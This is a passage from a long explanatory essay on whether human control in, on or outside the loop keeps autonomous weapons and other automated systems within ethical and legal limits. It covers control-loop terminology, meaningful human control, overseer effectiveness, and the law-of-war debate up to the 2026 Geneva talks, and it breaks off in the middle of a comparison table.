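# Whether human control can keep autonomous machines within ethical and legal limits

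## What do "in the loop", "outer loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Autonomous machines carry out tasks without a person steering each step. Some are weapons that pick their own targets. Others drive cars, score credit applicants or, as software agents, do jobs on a computer. Governments, armed forces and companies that use these machines often assure people that a person stays "in the loop". Many laws and policies assume that this person's presence will keep the machine within ethical and legal limits.

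The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that a 2024 White House framework barred US agencies from using AI meant to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Earlier in 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Two officials who say "in the loop" may have quite different arrangements in mind.

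### The loop and the person in it

In engineering, a control loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A sensor measures the state of something, a controller compares the measurement with a goal and picks an action, and a motor or valve carries the action out. Then the sensor measures the result and the cycle starts again. A thermostat controls room temperature this way. A heater on a timer runs without measuring the temperature, which engineers call open-loop control.

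Complex machines have layers of control loops. In a drone, the lowest loop might correct the motors many times a second to hold a heading, while a slower loop around it works out which heading leads to the destination. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) calls the lowest layer the "inner loop" and the next one up the "outer loop", and puts a human operator's intent at the top of the stack. According to *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), the inner loop corrects the vehicle's motion, while the outer loop corrects departures from the plan and has to cope with surprises in the surroundings. Both loops can be wholly automatic, so in engineering "outer loop" names a layer of control and doesn't imply that a person is part of it.

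A 1965 review for NASA, which DiNapoli cites, already sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-step scale of levels of automation. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives a revised wording of the scale. At the lowest level, a person does the whole task except for the machine's physical operation. At the next level, the person asks the computer to suggest options, and at the highest, the computer has complete control. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

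The middle levels matter most for human control. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. By the early 1980s automation had produced many supervisory jobs, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the people in them as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

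The best-known definitions of these terms in the weapons debate come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both without a command, but an operator supervises it and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch classed an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

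### Four positions

A person is in the loop when they must make or approve each consequential decision before the system acts. A bank clerk who must approve every refusal that a scoring program recommends is in the loop, and the program is called a decision-support system because it only recommends. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. A person in the outer loop sets tasks and limits beforehand and reviews results afterwards, but takes no part in single actions. People are out of the loop when nobody approves, watches or can stop the system while it acts.

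Which position suits a task depends largely on how much time there is for decisions and whether the operator can stay in contact with the machine. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, supervision where human decisions may come too slowly, and full autonomy where regular contact with an operator is impossible. The number of machines also matters. US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, argues that controlling each aircraft individually cannot scale to large teams. It proposes that the person stop piloting and instead set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation. This is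 mostly outer-loop work, though a commander who must authorise each strike is in the loop for strikes.

The outer loop and out of the loop look alike during the action, since nobody is present to stop it in either case. DiNapoli records that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The case for a separate term is that an outer-loop supervisor, unlike someone who switches a machine on and walks away, has thought about where the machine may act, will look at what it did, and can change the limits before it acts again. That may or may not be enough to keep the machine lawful.

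Other authors define these terms differently. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), "in the loop" means constant physical control, so a gunner who merely approved shots would not qualify. *Principles into Practice*, by military ethicists, adds "over the loop" for strategic oversight without detailed control. In software engineering, Morris (2026) uses "on the loop" in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* for developers who build and manage the process in which coding agents work, which is closer to the outer loop as defined above. Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* places the supervising engineer in the outer loop, but that engineer looks at the evidence and decides whether each result goes ahead, which amounts to approval. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reserves "outer loop" for deployment and calls the supervision of coding agents the "middle loop".

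Official terms differ too. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its vocabulary with the Pentagon's and found that the US directive's "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a supervising operator. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, a definition JURIST quotes in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is free to intervene.

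More fundamentally, the labels depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the terms, partly because they set no threshold for how much a person must contribute. *Humanwashing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a robot has a real loop of sensors and actuators but a decision system does not, and that describing a human as in, on or next to a "loop" explains little about who controls what.

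Both complaints are fair, but they count more against using the labels as a standard than against using them as a rough guide, provided the speaker names the decision in question. A person is in or on the loop only for a particular decision. A driver, for example, may be in the loop for lane changes or on the loop for speed.

### Gates, switches and questions

Two recent papers try to replace the picture of a loop with something more exact. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person's role is constitutive, meaning that it helps to make the decision, and the person works like a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the decision, the role is corrective, and the person works like a switch. The boundary falls exactly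 between levels 5 and 6 of the old scale. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in kind rather than one more step towards automation, because the person's silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement by time. Synchronous correction happens while the system runs, before a decision takes effect. Asynchronous correction comes from later review, such as a weekly audit, and changes only future behaviour. In anticipatory correction, a person sets the boundaries before the system operates. Asynchronous and anticipatory correction together make up the outer loop, although Baum and Laux classify both as "on the loop". For correction to count as anticipatory, they require that the person be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. This requirement also helps to separate the outer loop from design, because a choice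 that nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design.

One person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. A driver who can also adjust the distance at which emergency braking starts has anticipatory control over the braking.

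*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the person's answer can alter the result. It treats the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a model from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. The main test is whether the program makes any "real queries". A query is real if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A question whose answer the program ignores is not a real query. The person may also issue an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but this does not make a query real.

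This gives three setups:

- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real queries. It computes a fixed function of its input, and the person can only let it finish or halt it.
- In endpoint action the program asks exactly one real query, as its last step, and the person's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between the answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

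A route planner can work in all three ways. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several finished routes to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver, from when to leave to how many stops to make. Chiodo and colleagues admit that the mathematics does not determine what a person can cope with. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, but a driver could use only the questions.

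The two classifications disagree about an important case, in which an officer must approve each strike that a program proposes and can say only yes or no. For Baum and Laux, the officer is a gate, as fully in the loop as anyone can be. On Chiodo and colleagues' criteria, this is trivial monitoring, because the officer contributes nothing to the choice of target. Both are partly right, since the officer can prevent any strike but cannot steer the program towards a better one. For weapons, the formal model somewhat understates the value of the veto, because it treats a halt as the absence of an output, when not striking is often what the law requires. Chiodo and colleagues do acknowledge that the power to stop plays a crucial safety role.

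Neither paper claims that a person in the right place does the job well. If a system needs a clerk's approval before it acts, it still has to wait for that approval even when the clerk clicks "approve" without reading.

### Limits and their enforcement

A legal limit is a rule that a court or other authority can apply to the people and organisations behind a machine. Ethical limits are standards of right conduct, such as respect for the dignity of the people a decision affects. They bind the same people and organisations whether or not any law backs them, so a machine can operate within the law and still breach them.

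A person's position in, on or out of the loop does not by itself determine whether a machine stays within ethical and legal limits. According to *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, control over a weapon means that the operation goes as the commander intended and meets every applicable legal, ethical and other constraint, which may or may not require a person in or on the loop. The Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV hold in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that complying with the law of war does require "meaningful human control", meaning control informed and effective enough to carry legal and moral responsibility. Even so, a person need not exercise this control at the moment of firing. In their earlier *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the same bodies stressed the human decisions that come before deployment.

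International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets the strictest limits on weapons. Three of its duties come up constantly, and all three require judgement about the particular situation. Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and other military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality means that an attacker must hold back, even from a military target, if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a safer moment, or calling off an attack when the facts change. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a soldier has to understand another person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and it rejected roboticists' proposals for programming a machine to comply with IHL.

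To "enforce" such a duty can mean preventing a breach, stopping one in progress, or imposing consequences afterwards. As Chiodo and colleagues point out, European law on automated decisions requires developers to build in safeguards before use and also threatens liability when things go wrong. Each human position allows different kinds of enforcement. Someone in the loop can prevent a breach by withholding approval. Someone on the loop can stop a series of wrongful acts once it has begun, but can prevent a single act only if there is time to veto it. Someone in the outer loop can prevent breaches through limits set in advance and, through review, can start the process that leads to consequences. If nobody is in any of these positions, only limits already built into the machine can prevent a breach, though courts or commanders can still impose consequences on people later.

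### One air-defence battery in four positions

A battery of guns might protect a military base from rockets and mortar shells, with a town just beyond the fence. Radar detects an object, software classifies it and computes where to aim, and the guns fire. Such weapons date back to at least 1980, when the US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can search for, track and engage missiles by itself. They are also spreading. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically.

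All three IHL duties apply to the battery even though it shoots at munitions. The object might be a small civilian aircraft (distinction). Fragments from a successful interception can fall on the town and kill people (proportionality). Somebody has to decide where to place the guns and when to hold fire (precautions).

Comparing the positions requires a measure of control. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish set out six dimensions from NATO research, each a matter of degree. Three are how much the person knows about the situation, the state of the system, and how the system will behave. The others are how much time the person has, how freely they can choose among courses of action, and how far they can change what the system does.

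An operator in the loop controls one shot at a time, by approving it or not. Her screen shows a track, the software's classification and a recommended shot. She knows how the software has interpreted the radar signal, and perhaps a little more if someone has told her about air traffic that night. She has seconds at most to decide. Israel's Iron Dome sends its recommendation a split second after detection, and the operator must decide at once for the interception to work. If she hesitates, the guns don't fire and the rocket may land on the base.

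If the guns instead fire unless the operator stops them, her hesitation lets them fire, even though her screen may look exactly the same. For the C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter Singer, who put the time for an override at half a second. That is too short to check anything, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence, also makes her less likely to intervene. After a bad shot, she can still switch the battery off to prevent the next one. The C-RAM also shows how hard the labels are to apply. A US Army publication states that a human operator certifies the target, which would put that operator in the loop, while Singer describes only a veto. Germany's Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether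 the operator who "monitors" it could override it or only watch.

A person in the outer loop controls the weapon in advance, for example as a commander who sets a battery's rules the day before. Boardman and McNeish name point defence, the close protection of a single site, as a case where real-time supervision may be too slow and control has to come earlier. The commander can restrict the hours of operation, forbid fire over the town, limit which sizes and speeds of object count as targets, and set conditions under which the battery shuts itself down. He has hours to decide and can consult a lawyer, the flight schedule and the record of earlier firings. But he does not know what will fly over the base that night. If a medical helicopter takes off unannounced, the battery will apply rules that were written without it in mind. The next morning he can read the log and change any of the rules,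 but he cannot undo shots the battery has already fired.

Finally, suppose the command post loses its link to the battery during an attack while the crew is in a shelter. The guns keep firing under their existing settings, but the people are out of the loop because nobody can see the tracks or reach the switch. The ban on firing over the town still works if the software applies it correctly. But if the battery starts classifying birds as shells, or the attack ends and civilian flights resume, no one will notice until someone restores the link or walks out to the guns.

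## Why would a person in the loop keep a machine within the rules?

The operator who approves each shot of the air-defence battery has an obvious practical effect, because the guns wait for her. It is less obvious why her approval should keep the battery lawful. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how an intuition "hardens into an institutional standard" in military operations: the higher the stakes, the more essential it becomes to keep a human in the loop. Written out in steps, the reasoning behind that standard is roughly this:

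1. Legal and ethical rules bind persons, and a machine is not a person.
2. Applying the rules takes judgement about the particular situation.
3. The person in the loop has that judgement.
4. The person in the loop can stop the machine.
5. Therefore the machine stays within the rules.

Steps 1 and 2 are general claims about rules. Steps 3 and 4 are about one person at one post, so they may be true of the day shift but not the night shift. The steps also don't establish the conclusion, because someone who can stop a machine won't necessarily do so.

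### What the person is there to do

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three roles of a weapon's operator in the center's report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). As essential operator, the person does part of the task that the weapon can't do properly alone, such as recognising the target. As moral agent, she decides whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying the target is worth the danger to people nearby. As fail-safe, she steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

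The role of essential operator shrinks as machines improve. Scharre compares it to chess. In 2016 he thought a human and a program playing as a team were better than a program alone, except in fast games with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, where the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected that time limit to rise until the human added nothing at any speed. Skill would then be only a temporary reason to keep a person in the loop, so Scharre (2017) asked which decisions in war we would still want people to make if we had all the technology we could imagine.

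One answer is that a person can exercise the judgement that the law of war requires. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this law places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that its drafters expected people to use their own judgement for each attack. Scharre made a similar point in a lecture covered in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*: "An autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is." On this view, if no person judges whether an attack is proportionate, nobody has complied with the duty, even if the attack harms no civilians.

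The main objection to human control is that machines might produce better results without it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that they could one day obey the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and engineers can program them to fire more cautiously. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that a better average would not make human control unnecessary. In adversarial tests, where researchers search for inputs that fool a system, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better overall record than soldiers could still attack a bus that any soldier would have spared. So a person can add protection even if she makes more mistakes than the machine, as long as she makes different ones. She has to examine the case herself,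 because an operator who simply accepts the machine's answer will repeat its mistakes.

Judgement of context also matters where the law doesn't forbid an act. In the same lecture, Scharre, a former soldier, recalled a little girl who was scouting for enemy fighters. He thought that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her, which would have been legal but unethical.

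### Who decides to kill

The dignity argument holds that a person should make life-and-death decisions even if a machine would make the same ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini take it from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who builds on Thomas Nagel. Sparrow argues that even in war, people must acknowledge one another as persons, and a decision to kill must be compatible with that relationship. When a weapon picks its own target, the relationship is missing because nobody decides whether that person should live, and Sparrow finds this absence of any human intention profoundly disrespectful.

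Susanne Burri, another philosopher, answers that a lion hunting its prey shows no disrespect, and neither does a robot following its program. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier can still decide to spare a lawful target. Burri's comparison is also weak because nobody sends the lion. If there is disrespect, it comes from the people who arranged for the robot to kill without anyone making the decision.

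A more serious difficulty for Sparrow is that a gunner who shells a distant trench also knows nothing about the individuals in it. If dignity requires a decision about each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it. If a general decision to attack is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a known enemy position might meet the requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with dignity. Long-range weapons pose a similar problem for related arguments, including the claim, which Heller (2023) examines, that only humans put themselves at risk.

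According to the dignity argument, unlike the others, a human decision is itself one of the ethical limits. If the argument is sound, a machine that kills without a human decision has crossed that limit, however accurate it is. But the argument gives no reason to think that the person will prevent any other breach.

### Catching errors and answering for them

A person can serve as a fail-safe without being better than the machine at its ordinary task, because she only has to notice when something makes no sense. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report any attack to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.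 CNAS observes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". Nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have responded to a warning, but Petrov caught an error that the machine could not.

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a less encouraging record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, with people in the loop both times. Scharre still counts the crews as a safeguard, because they regained control and halted the system before it could hit more aircraft. A fully autonomous battery with the same fault might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition. This is a good reason to have a person who can stop the machine, but a weaker one than step 5 requires, because the crews limited the damage without preventing the two losses.

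The remaining reason is accountability. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a commander who could not have foreseen what an autonomous weapon would do may have had neither, and that its programmers and manufacturers can make similar excuses. Compensation from the state would repair harm but would not condemn the act, as a conviction does. A person with real control over the weapon would therefore close this responsibility gap. Roff and Moyes add that people who expect consequences adjust their conduct beforehand. This gives the person a motive to use her power to stop the machine, which helps with the gap before step 5.

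### From presence to "meaningful human control"

All four grounds depend on the person doing more than sitting at the console. The phrase "meaningful human control" made this explicit. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted such control over every individual attack.

Roff and Moyes derive the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. An operator who is only formally in the loop therefore doesn't meet the demand. Roff and Moyes admit that "meaningful" is largely a placeholder, because governments still have to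 settle which form of control is necessary.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to define the term by studying how people use weapons today. They found three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful, and proper design, testing and training give them effective control. A year later, Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Much of what both lists require happens long before anyone fires. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, drew on studies of recent operations to conclude that control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians.

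Roff and Moyes insist on a fresh human judgement for each attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without an order. But the law doesn't define how large an area or how long a period one "attack" may cover. If a weapon searches a region for a class of objects, the whole operation could count as one attack, and a single approval could then cover weeks of fighting.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped governments with different positions discuss it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini credit this "constructive ambiguity" with part of the idea's success. Engineers had more trouble with the vagueness. Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that interpretations diverged as the idea spread to automated driving and robotic surgery.

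### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin their theory of such control with everyday responsibility. On John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, yet stay inside because his phobia keeps that reason from moving him. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and they set two conditions for the combination of people and machine.

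The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief must follow the truth in situations that did not occur as well as in the one that did. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if children were present. A system that tracks this reason would detect children if they were there, would not report them if they weren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly. A good test score doesn't prove that a system can do this. The two describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It did well until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it got wrong.

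The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

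One example illustrates both conditions. A drone is sent to destroy an arms store, and the commander wants no strike if children are nearby. The drone's software learned to recognise children from pictures taken at schools and playgrounds, and in practice it responds to those surroundings rather than to the children. At the arms store it reports no children, and an operator reads the report and approves the strike. The system fails the tracking condition because it would have given the same report if children had been playing outside. The operator's approval does not correct this failure, since she knows only what the software reports.

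Now suppose engineers fix the fault, and the software recognises children reliably in the open but not under trees. The programmers know this but let the commander decide where the drone flies. The commander knows she will answer for the strike, but nobody has trained her on the software's limits, and she believes it works everywhere. Tracing fails because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. If she learns about this limit and sends the drone only over open ground, both conditions could hold, even if no operator approves the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result in principle, but they doubt that current systems and training are good enough in most battlefield conditions.

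On their account, however, a machine can be fully under human control and still break the rules. To gain the military advantage of an unlawful attack, a commander may knowingly use a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she understands both the weapon and her own guilt. It is therefore under meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. This example fits a little awkwardly with their condition about "relevant moral reasons", and they concede that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

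### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, while Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. If any of these is missing, the five-step argument fails, though not always at the same step.

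Step 4 is false if the overseer lacks causal power. The stop button may be broken, or the organisation may routinely ignore what the overseer does. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". A worker who can halt a production line does have causal power, even if halting it is very expensive. How much power is enough depends on the machine. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that rates university applicants may only need staff who can disregard the rating. Time pressure can also take causal power away. Singer, for example, puts the time available for overriding the C-RAM at half a second.

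A lack of epistemic access undermines step 3. An operator who is excellent at assessing proportionality may still be unable to assess a particular shot, because her screen shows only a track and a recommendation. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her intervention would change. The order in which she receives information also matters. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it, so one proposed remedy is to withhold the score until the judge has formed a view.

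Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. It can fail without anyone being at fault. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. She is trained and has a working stop button, but step 3 fails while her attention is elsewhere because she isn't judging anything. If she has a seizure, step 4 fails as well. A quick reaction can still count as self-controlled, for example when someone hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker.

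Steps 1 to 4 can all be true and the conclusion still false if the person overseeing the machine lacks fitting intentions. A racist overseer of an admissions system may understand it perfectly and use his power to overrule high ratings for applicants of colour. Conflicting duties can also cause problems, as when a personnel manager has to pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfair ratings, and one task interferes with the other. Accountability can backfire too, because staff who must file a report each time they override the system may let a bad output stand. Better jobs may help, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the person will use her power to keep the machine within the rules.

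According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who lacks any of them is a poor safeguard, and blaming her for the harm would be unfair. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

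Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each condition is enough, because it depends on the context. But they also say that an overseer knows enough if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, which comes close to defining sufficient knowledge by whether she succeeds. To learn whether a real overseer is effective, someone has to measure her knowledge, power and attention separately from the outcome, then check whether they predict it.

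A person in the loop can be expected to keep a machine within the rules if she has the power to change what it does, knows enough about the case, can keep her attention on it and wants the rules kept. Her presence guarantees none of these conditions. The Modern War Institute article argues that oversight becomes less effective in a crisis, when decisions are urgent and information is incomplete. If so, the person would be least reliable when the stakes are highest. Researchers can gather evidence on this by planting errors in a machine's recommendations and counting how many of them people catch, or by comparing the time an operator needs to check a target with the time the weapon allows.

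## What does the law of war require of the people in control?

Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the law already requires a fresh human judgement for each attack, as Roff and Moyes wanted. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about general rules that states wrote with human attackers in mind. Diplomats in Geneva have drafted a text on how those rules apply to weapons that select their own targets, and they agreed on a version of it in September 2026.

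### Duties of people and tasks of machines

IHL applies to every weapon, and its duties fall on people and on the parties to a conflict. States that agree on little else about autonomous weapons accept this. In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) produced a running draft. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), includes the sentence "IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines." If the air-defence battery beside the town shoots down a civilian aircraft, the people who placed it there, set its rules and switched it on may have broken the law. The battery itself has no legal duties, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to its software.

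People's legal duties don't by themselves require a person to decide on each shot, since people have long used instruments to carry out such duties. An officer who identifies an aircraft by radar, for example, may have verified it properly without seeing it. The disagreement is over how much of the work a person may leave to the instrument, and how long before the shot the person's involvement may end.

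Most of the argument is about the duty to verify targets. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The law professor Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this duty is also customary law, which generally binds even states that haven't joined the treaty.

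### When must the checking be finished?

An operator who picks a particular building and sends a missile at it must verify before launch that the building is a lawful target. The law is less clear when she picks only a category of target. If she sends a weapon to search a valley for enemy armoured vehicles that match a stored profile, nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will find two hours later.

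According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch. On this reading, she may launch only if she can establish at noon that whatever the weapon attacks in the valley will be a lawful target. Sari disagrees. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object the attack will strike. He argues that the duty applies to the actual vehicle and continues until that vehicle is identified, so the operator can do much of the verification at noon but not all of it.

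Verification also affects proportionality. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the people in control must first verify that the target is one. Until they do, they can't settle how to weigh the civilian harm. That weighing may lead to different decisions about a tank alone in a field and the same tank next to a school.

Sari's reading fits the duty better, since nobody can fully verify a target that nobody has identified. But it creates a problem that the ICRC's reading avoids. If the duty continues after launch and no person is watching, only the weapon's sensors and software can carry out the rest of it, and the ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Some of that work is factual, such as matching a shape to the profile. Deciding that vehicles of this type are lawful targets is a legal judgement, but the operator can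 make it beforehand. A crew trying to surrender is a harder case, because recognising the surrender and drawing the legal conclusion are almost the same act, and the operator can do neither beforehand.

Other lawyers think the law is stricter. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, argued in 2016 that attackers must exercise discretion and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. In 2021, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated three questions as open: how far ahead an attacker may make the required assessments, how long they stay valid once the weapon is active, and whether someone has to keep them up to date. These questions may matter more in practice than whether a human "decides", because the answers determine how much time and ground one decision can cover.

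### The December 2025 draft

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They chose a neutral word that could mean a binding protocol or a political declaration. The group had to act by consensus, so any state could block a result. It met for 30 days over three years, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft during the talks.

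The December version prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". For other autonomous weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures states should take to secure that control. A responsible chain of command would operate the weapon, and a human would assess the legal obligations. Those responsible would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

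"Context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much control is enough. The measures are more informative, because they describe control that people exercise mainly before the weapon acts. A limit on the number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake autonomously" makes sense only if the weapon may carry out more than one without a new order. The draft also called for a means of deactivating the weapon in time, but allowed a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism as an alternative. So it didn't require a person in the loop, or even on the loop. The commander who sets the battery's hours, forbids fire over the town and restricts which objects count as targets would have met much of what the draft required from the outer loop. Whether such limits can replace a person at the moment of action is a practical question that diplomats can't settle by drafting.

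### What the group adopted in September 2026

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and the group's last session began on 31 August. On the final evening, 4 September, the chair proposed to stop the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted the report by consensus.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes the weapons concerned, sets out restrictions on those that can't comply with the law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The table below shows what became of each point in the December draft.

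| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, apparently as two concepts |
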